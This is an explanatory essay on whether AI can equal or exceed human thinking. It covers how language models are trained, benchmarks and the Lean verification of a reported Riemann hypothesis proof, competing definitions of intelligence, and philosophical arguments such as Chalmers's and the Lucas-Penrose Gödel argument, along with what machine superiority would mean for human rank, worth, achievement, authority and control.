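# Whether AI Can Match or Surpass Human Thinking, and What That Would Mean for Human Intellectual Standing

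## The question and the background it needs

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said he feared that computers would soon leave humanity "eclipsed". For most of his career he had thought that machines capable of this were hundreds of years away.

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will equal or exceed human thinking, in most or all subjects, is about as old as the electronic computer. It drew renewed attention in November 2026, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians regarded it as the most important open problem in their subject. Elon Musk, who has invested heavily in AI, declared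 that superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, was not persuaded. As NDTV reported in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that fully self-driving cars still do not exist, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice.

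Arguments like this one tend to shift between three separate questions. The first is whether a machine could ever match human thinking, given unlimited time and engineering, which is a question for philosophy, logic and neuroscience. The second is whether machines are about to do so, which depends on measurement and forecasting, and the answer can change within months. The third is what would follow for the standing of human minds. This is mostly a question of ethics and politics, and a person can work on it without believing that such machines are coming soon, or at all. Musk and LeCun were disputing how far machines have got, and neither man's post bears on what people would lose if Musk were right.

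Whether AI can match human thinking is a separate question from what that would mean for human standing, but people sometimes let their answer to one settle the other. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described an early example, the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He suspected that this feeling was strongest among intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection called for consolation rather than refutation. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude, when a system solves a famous problem, that human minds now matter less. That conclusion assumes that minds matter in proportion to what they can solve, which no proof or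 test score can establish.

### How current systems are made

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Developers train it to predict text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A training program runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, so no programmer sets the weights by hand.

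In pre-training, the first stage, the examples are mostly text. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. A network predicts the last line of a worked sum better if its weights encode some arithmetic, and encoding grammar, chemistry or the plot of a detective story likewise helps it predict other text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers run this stage over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

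The next stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training program rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs. In mathematics and programming, another program can often judge them by comparing an answer with the known one or running the code to see whether it works. The model can then attempt a problem many times without being shown a solution, while training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. As a result, it may find methods that no person wrote down. This process also helps explain why models have made such marked progress in subjects where a program can check the work.

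Turing had tried something similar on a small scale. He proposed building a "child machine" and educating it with rewards and punishments, and he reported teaching one such machine a few things. He also saw that a reward carries very little information, so the teacher needs another channel as well. In current systems, an enormous quantity of text provides that channel.

During 2025, developers got a growing share of their performance gains by letting models work longer when answering. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against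 each line, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra steps use more computing power, and a model can get stuck repeating them without making progress.

Developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a program that runs code. With these tools, the model can work as an agent. It makes a plan, takes a step, reads the result and continues towards a goal that a user has set. Developers can also run many agents at once, with some trying competing approaches and others checking the work. Comparing a machine with a person may therefore mean comparing a large team of agents with one individual.

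None of this gives the developers a readable account of how the finished model reaches an answer. Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". People mostly have to test a model to find out what it can do.

### Benchmarks and formal proofs

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions, and by late 2025 leading models scored above 80% on it. Such scores are hard to interpret because a model may be recalling answers if the questions leaked into its training text, and the questions may cover only a narrow range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and performance in real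 work.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, goes further and argues that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition do not yet exist. In the episode that Quanta Magazine introduces in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), one of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do mathematics. Hans tapped out correct answers with his hoof by stopping when he noticed tiny, unwitting movements in people who knew the answer, so the test measured his ability to read posture rather than his arithmetic. Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they also study minds that cannot explain themselves.

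A formal proof allows a much firmer check, though the check covers less. Mathematicians write ordinary proofs for other mathematicians and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. A formal proof spells out everything in a language such as Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, so that a program can check each step against fixed rules of logic.

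Alpöge released his proof in this form, as 17 million lines of Lean code, and its checking shows what the method involves. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), went through four conditions:

- The formal statement has to express the Riemann hypothesis correctly. Here it came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
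- The code has to compile, that is, to run through Lean without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The theorem at the end has to be exactly the intended statement. Two independent tools made the comparison, because a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would be useless.
- The proof has to be valid. Several checking programs confirmed it, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages.

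The top of that list requires human judgement, since no program can tell whether a definition captures what mathematicians mean by it. The rest is mechanical. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. It posted the statement a few hours before the Lean and Mathlib communities published their result, which is hard-to-dispute evidence that the proof is correct. No checking program can resolve the association's other complaint, that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the proof. A check also does not show that a theorem is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, whom the Simons Foundation quotes in *From Trust to Verification* (2026), observes that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not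 interesting.

### Ability and experience

Benchmarks and proofs bear on cognitive ability, the capacity to perform mental tasks such as reasoning, remembering, learning or planning. A being is conscious, by contrast, if it has experiences, so that it feels like something to be that being. A pocket calculator has a little cognitive ability and, as far as anyone can tell, no experiences, while a newborn baby, roughly speaking, has experiences but little cognitive ability.

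The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that if the only proof of thought is to feel oneself thinking, nobody can be sure that other people think either. In practice, people don't require that proof of each other. An examiner who wants to know whether a student understands a poem asks questions about it, and Turing saw no reason to treat a machine differently. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

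His reply is too quick if the question is whether machines feel, because people have reasons for crediting one another with experience that do not apply to a computer, such as shared biology. If the question is about ability, the reply does not need the comparison with other minds. A proof that passes the checks is correct whether or not whatever found it felt any effort, and an employer who replaces a translator with a program does so because of the translations. Experience is relevant to the moral question, since whether a machine matters for its own sake may well depend on whether it has experiences. Some of the reasons for thinking that people matter for their own sake may depend on experience too.

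### From Turing to the language models

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly. He also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and mentioned chess as a possible starting point. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion".

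In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It won largely by searching some 200 million positions a second and judging them by criteria that its engineers and chess advisers had largely supplied. That approach worked poorly for Go, because the number of possible moves is far larger and nobody could write down good criteria. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to several commentators but turned out to be strong. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that mathematics may just have had its own "Move 37".

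Deep Blue could only play chess, and AlphaGo could only play Go. Language models broadened the claim to thinking in general, because a single system could write an essay, explain a joke and correct a program. ChatGPT made them widely known at the end of 2022. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in a contest for school students. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, nevertheless lists problems that require novel insight among those most experts agreed AI could not solve. Later results count against that entry. De Toffoli and Duede, who are not AI enthusiasts, describe a series of AI results in 2026 that began in May with the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture and ended in November with the Riemann hypothesis.

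### Five senses of intellectual standing

Intellectual standing is the position humans hold because of their thinking. It covers at least five things, and people can lose some without losing the others.

| Sense | What it is | What losing it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The place of human minds in a comparison of ability | Machines do better at the tasks in question |
| Worth | How much people matter for their own sake | People have a weaker claim to care and respect |
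| Achievement | The value of what people discover, make or come to understand, and the credit for it | Human discovery no longer merits the effort or the praise |
| Authority | Being the source whose judgement others have good reason to accept | People should believe the machine over the human expert |
| Control | The power to decide what happens, including what machines do | Machines, or the few who own them, decide, and others cannot overrule them |

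The reactions to the Riemann proof show how differently people can be troubled by one event. Yates was writing about rank when he said that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" to see the problem solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, as the International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That is a worry about achievement, and it has a practical side: the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay Alpöge under rules that predate such systems. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote mainly about authority and control, and objected to a model in which scientists entrust their research to machines that corporations own. Alexandr Wang, who runs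 AI at Meta, one of those corporations, also warned against a "handover" of society to AI, according to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*

A person can lose standing in one sense and keep it in others. Turing, explaining why his game ignores physical abilities, remarked that nobody would wish to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. A runner who loses that race has lost rank, and by a very large margin. But her friends and her doctor owe her exactly what they owed her before, so her worth is unchanged, and her best marathon time is still something to be proud of.

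Being surpassed at thinking may be harder to dismiss than being surpassed at running. As Turing noticed, many people have believed that the mind is what makes humans special, while few have believed this about speed. An aeroplane's speed also gives a runner no reason to doubt her own judgement, but a machine that reasons better than she does might give her good grounds to follow its advice instead. If enough people did the same, humans' loss of rank could lead to a loss of authority and then of control.

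## What it means to match or surpass human thinking

Two people can agree on every fact about the Riemann proof and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived. One may judge a system by the hardest problem it has solved, and the other by whether it can learn to do everything an ordinary 17-year-old can. Researchers have proposed definitions to settle such disputes, but the definitions differ on whether intelligence is skill or the capacity to acquire it, and on whether it should be measured against humans at all.

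### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without the human yardstick. They took well-known informal definitions, found their common core in the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent: anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, whether it is a program or a person pressing buttons.
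- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
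- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is therefore its average success across environments, weighted heavily toward simple ones. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A polynomial can also produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but examiners would mark 58 wrong because its rule is needlessly complicated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights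 need some other defence. Legg and Hutter concede that even the choice of programming language used to measure complexity can change how two agents rank.

The formula cannot show whether machines have surpassed people. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Nobody knows how a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that a person might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms. If an algorithm did outscore a person, few people would conclude that it thinks better, since most of the environments in the sum interest no one.

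### Having a skill and acquiring one

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects the idea of a universal scale. He compares the mind to the body, which can climb mountains and play basketball but is useless on the surface of Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, for instance, but if they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. Chollet therefore measures intelligence only over tasks that matter to people. What he measures is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes:

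skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system performs once it has learned the task, and Chollet weights it by the value people place on the task. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of a good solution that goes beyond the simplest rule fitting the training examples. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 "no" and 0.15 "yes". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "yes". If the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "yes", that rule fails and the system needs a better one.

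Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by priors and experience because developers can otherwise raise a system's skill by giving it more built-in knowledge or training. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

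LeCun's remark that teenagers learn to drive in 20 hours is an argument about this kind of efficiency, but it leaves out prior knowledge. A 17-year-old starts her first lesson with many years of watching things move, and with what Chollet takes to be innate expectations, such as that objects do not vanish or pass through each other. These belong in the denominator along with the 20 hours. Including them may not close the gap between machines and people, but nobody has a good estimate of how large they are.

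*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, as in Chollet's definition, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only true one, and he grants that performance is the right measure when people only want the task done. The difference between skill and learning efficiency matters for the claim that machines will surpass people. A system that learned inefficiently, from more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, may still translate better than any human translator. It would have surpassed translators in skill but not in Chollet's sense of intelligence, and their employers would care only about the skill.

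### Levels and a list of abilities

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, mostly set learning aside and grade what a system can do. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches humans across most cognitive abilities.) Their scale, which comes from Google DeepMind, has a level 0 for things that are not AI and five levels above it:

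| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

The scheme classes each system as narrow or general AI and gives it one of these grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the general systems of about 2024 reached only the "Emerging" level. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also criticised the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of it.

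The phrase "skilled adults" makes the scale stricter than it looks. The median skilled violinist is far better than the median adult, who can't play at all. A system that only matched the average adult at each task would often fall short of "Competent".

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with one well-educated adult. The 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind them. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. One standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch,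 and build their list from the rest.

Their ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or recalling the main conflict in a film seen last weekend.

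GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27% on this scale, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged", meaning that a system can be far above people at some tasks and below them at others that people find easy.

A score of 100% is a demanding standard for humans too. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it means mastering every tested ability, which a college degree does not guarantee. Many well-educated adults would fall short, perhaps in calculus or in keeping a rhythm.

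### Adding up an uneven profile

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and 0% on storing long-term memories. Its arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by ten, which is 90%. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the scores, which is 0% because one score is zero. The system is therefore either 90% or 0% of the way to AGI, depending on which mean is used.

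Using the arithmetic mean implies that abilities can stand in for each other, so that a point gained in mathematics makes up for a point lost in memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weighting a system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory still gets nine points towards general intelligence for its speed. Using the geometric mean implies that abilities multiply each other's usefulness, so nothing can make up for lacking one entirely. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If a system has 100% on nine other abilities and its memory score rises from 0% to 1%, its arithmetic mean goes from 90 to 90.1, while its geometric mean jumps from 0 to 63.

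In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues for stricter averages, reasoning that a weak component limits the whole system. He gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58 (one point above the published total), a geometric mean of 16, and a score of 0 on the still stricter harmonic mean. The geometric mean is above 0 only because he replaces the zero for memory with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's result on his preferred score, which averages over a range of means, is 24.

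He is right that strengths do not always compensate for weaknesses, but the strict averages give bad results when applied to people. A woman deaf from birth would score close to zero for auditory processing, so her geometric mean could be close to zero too, however well she reasons. No one should accept a measure of general intelligence with that result. The arithmetic mean does a little better, but it would still rate her as 90% of a general intelligence at most, which is hardly sensible either.

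The right average depends on what the system is for. A mathematician who wants one proof may not care whether the system remembers her tomorrow, but a company that wants a colleague for the next five years will care very much. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory does not specify the weights, the memory conditions or the averaging rule. Anyone who announces an AGI score should therefore explain how they chose all three.

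### Which humans, and under what conditions

Whether AI matches or surpasses human thinking also depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a system outperforms 60% of the practitioners in every profession that consists of mental work. It would beat a typical adult at nearly everything, except perhaps their own job. It would lose to the best person in every field, so a client with a difficult tax case would still be better off hiring a very good tax lawyer. But no human is a better-than-average lawyer, radiologist, translator and engineer all at once, so the system would surpass every human in the breadth of its competence.

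This system is a Competent AGI by Morris and colleagues' thresholds. It fails the test in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which requires "full" AGI to do what even the most capable people do and compares it to ten outstanding people rolled into one. It falls further short of the superintelligence that OpenAI has talked about, which Fortune (2024) reported would be more intelligent than all humans put together. People using these different definitions could still agree about everything the system can do.

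A comparison of AI and human thinking depends as much on the conditions as on who is being compared. Chollet cites multiplying ten-digit numbers as a task that exceeds human working memory. Most people can do it with a pencil, though, and with a phone they can do it as fast as they can type. Current AI systems also depend on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that web search hides a model's unreliable recall, and that a very long input hides its inability to store memories by letting it reread everything. That criticism is fair if the question is what the model can do unaided. But a person would also lose a lot without her notebook and library, so a comparison should allow tools to both sides or to neither.

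How well a system performs can depend heavily on how much time and money it is given. Suppose it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. In 100 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In mathematics, where a proof checker can reject the failures, a developer with enough computing power can therefore turn a poor solver into a good one. A mathematician also makes many failed attempts, but hers may take up a career. Whether the system matches her depends on whether both are given an hour, the same budget, or as long as they like.

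### Four test cases

People can judge a definition of intelligence more easily by applying it to cases they already have an opinion about. The entries below follow from the definitions, though nobody has run most of these tests.

| Case | Universal intelligence | Learning efficiency | Levels of AGI | Ten abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Almost none | None, since it learns nothing | Probably level 0 | About 1%, for quick arithmetic |
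| Deep Blue, the chess computer | Very low | None in the machine | Virtuoso, but narrow | Close to 0% |
| A Go program with a blind spot | Very low | Low, after vast practice at one game | Narrow, with the grade in doubt | Close to 0% |
| A research team | Probably high | High | Superhuman at its research | At most 100% |

Nobody can match a calculator at long division, yet it seems absurd to call a calculator intelligent. Most of the definitions exclude it because it can do only one thing. The levels scale puts it at level 0, but the scale's first principle, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's list, is to judge capabilities and not processes. By capability alone, the calculator should be a superhuman narrow AI, so putting it at level 0 requires looking at how it works.

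Deep Blue's grade comes from the version of the levels table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that records which actions have worked, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it. Chollet attributes the intelligence in this case to the engineers.

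The third case is a Go program that beats every professional in normal play but loses to an odd strategy that a good amateur can learn. OpenAI Five lost in much the same way. It is hard to say whether the Go program is superhuman, because it beats the champion, the champion beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the program, so the three can't be ranked in order. A percentile hides this cycle, because it depends on which opponents and styles of play the tester includes. The weakness may hardly matter in a tournament, but in a job such as fraud detection, where someone gains by making the system fail, people will use the odd strategy against it.

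Being "better than every human" may mean little. A good research team designs experiments, checks proofs and writes software better than any one of its members could, so by the levels scale it is already superhuman in its own field. Few people find this alarming or even interesting. Chollet observes that companies, and science as an institution, fit common definitions of intelligence, and that people don't call them intelligent because they don't resemble a person. Neither a team nor a machine can score above 100% on the ten-ability scale, so that scale can show that a system has matched a well-educated adult, but not that it has surpassed one.

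Human teamwork also casts doubt on using the lone individual as the standard. Mitchell said in an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that human generality comes more from people's "social embedding" than from their individual intelligence. If so, a test that isolates one person from colleagues and books removes much of what makes human thinking powerful. A language model taking the same test keeps a large part of it, because millions of people wrote its training text.

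### When the standard moves

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov, although it could only play chess. Most people concluded that chess does not require general intelligence, rather than that Deep Blue had it.

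The writer Pamela McCorduck described a habit now known as the "AI effect". Whenever a computer learned to do something, such as playing good checkers, critics said it was "not thinking". Legg and Hutter give an older example. People once considered memorising and calculating hallmarks of human intelligence, and both are now trivial for a machine. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who predicted in 2014 that his own profession would do the same. If machines take over much of what mathematicians now call research, he wrote, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation.'"

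Chollet defends the critics. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it brilliantly must have learned it, using abilities that would have served her in other tasks. Her skill is evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue did not acquire its skill that way, so its victories are not evidence that it could do anything else. It is therefore fair to draw different conclusions about a person and a machine from the same score.

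The defence succeeds in blocking the inference from chess to other abilities, but it doesn't restore Kasparov's rank in chess. Deep Blue won the match, even if its method was "brute force". The defence also weakens as a system's range of skills grows. A critic can easily attribute one skill to special preparation, but this is harder with a language model that does many kinds of work, unless the critic can show that its developers prepared it for each.

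Changing the standard corrects a bad test when the critic can say what ability the test was meant to detect and how the machine passed without that ability. People who stopped crediting the horse Clever Hans with arithmetic could point to the human movements he was reading. A critic of Deep Blue can propose changing the rules of chess to see whether the machine adapts as well as a human player. Chollet published his definition of intelligence along with ARC, a new benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles, which gave others a way to prove him wrong.

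Changing the test merely protects a conclusion when the only objection to the old test is that a machine has passed it. Ellenberg's remark is harmless as a prediction about careers, since mathematicians have always handed over routine work and moved on to something harder. But it would be useless as a rule for judging machines, because if everything a computer does counts as computation, no computer could ever do mathematics, whatever it proved. Before November 2026, hardly anyone would have called a proof of the Riemann hypothesis computation. Anyone who calls it that now needs a reason they could have given before then.

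Enthusiasts move the standard too, usually by lowering it. The lowest general grade on the levels scale has "AGI" in its name, so a salesman could claim to have achieved AGI with a chatbot that performs like an unskilled person. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and they point out that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent. Anyone who declares superintelligence because a system proved one theorem, however great, has dropped the requirement that the system excel at nearly everything.

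Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, told Understanding AI that the standard set for AI in mathematics keeps rising in a predictable way. People said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and later that a machine that could win contests would never do research. Several of his colleagues now expect AI to be bad at "theory-building", the invention of new definitions and frameworks. They may be right, but they can still say in advance what would count as a new theory and who should judge it.

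## Whether a machine could match human thought in principle

Some critics think that logic, physics or the nature of understanding rules out a machine that thinks as well as a person, so no test result could settle much. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave two arguments that such a machine is possible. He wrote both as numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

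### Copying the brain and repeating evolution

The emulation argument, slightly simplified, runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI, unless something such as a nuclear war or a ban prevents it.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to treat the brain differently. Emulating a brain means simulating its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its owner's behavior. An emulation of a tax lawyer would have to give advice about as good as hers, but it wouldn't have to think the same thoughts at the same times. Chalmers supports the second premise by claiming that a computer can simulate physical processes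 as closely as anyone likes.

His evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical means and without a miracle.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI.
3. So there will be human-level AI, again unless something prevents it.

Chalmers expects engineers to be much faster than evolution because they have some foresight and evolution has none. But evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, and it may have been extremely lucky. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion, anyone wondering about it would be living on such a planet, so the fact that it arose here does not show that it is easy to produce. The argument gives good reason to believe that a process without any understanding can arrange matter so that it thinks, but much less reason to expect engineers to do the same in a particular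 century.

Chalmers considered his premises satisfied if human-level AI arrived "within centuries," and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He argued separately that human-level AI would lead to something greater. Besides brain emulation, he listed machine learning and direct programming as possible routes to human-level AI. Language models use machine learning, so they could succeed even if nobody emulates a brain.

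A dualist can reject the claim that the brain is a machine by holding that something nonphysical, such as a soul, changes what the brain does, and engineers may have no way to copy it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence that anything nonphysical affects neurons, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. Most of the well-known objections to AI assume that the brain is physical and concern other obstacles.

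### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms and rules that a computer could apply can prove every true statement of arithmetic. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction.

For a system F, Gödel constructed a statement about numbers, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, G would be false, and F would also prove a contradiction. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means G is true.

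The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* and other work. In outline:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's ability to prove things about arithmetic is the same as some machine's, and so the same as some system F.
2. F is consistent, so it cannot prove its statement G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
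4. She can therefore establish something that F cannot, so her ability is not the same as F's.
5. This works for every machine, so no machine can match her.

The argument fails at step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional as well as she can. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be equivalent to her own mathematical ability, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If she is such a system, she can't prove it either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made essentially this point in 1960. She also can't rely on her consistency seeming obvious, because people have been wrong about such things. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were truths of logic, until Bertrand Russell pointed out to him in a 1902 letter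 that they led to a contradiction.

People seem to have much the same kind of blind spot. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley considered a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, though anyone else can assert it consistently. This doesn't show that everyone else has a kind of intelligence that Lucas lacks.

Turing answered the objection in 1950, before Lucas published it. He accepted that any particular machine will get some questions wrong or never answer them, but noted that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who can answer a question one machine cannot has not beaten all machines at once, because another machine may be able to answer it.

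The theorem also restricts actual AI systems less than it may seem to. It limits what a consistent system can prove, but a language model can also give answers it hasn't proved, including wrong ones, and revise them. When asked whether G is true, it can answer that G is true if F is consistent and that F probably is, and a mathematician can't honestly say much more.

Penrose thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build a device that exploits the same processes. The device would be artificial and could think, though it would not be a computer in the ordinary sense. So even if Penrose's argument succeeded, it would rule out only ordinary computers.

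Penrose and Hofstadter came to opposite conclusions about AI, but both thought self-reference was central to it. Hofstadter believed intelligence had a lot to do with "strange loops", in which a system comes to represent itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, points out that nobody had to build such loops into language models. Developers give models instructions about their role, but he argues that models do not need these instructions to behave intelligently. Models can still discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can. In his view, they gained this ability as a by-product of learning to talk about everything else, much as anyone with an alphabet and a grammar can write sentences about sentences.

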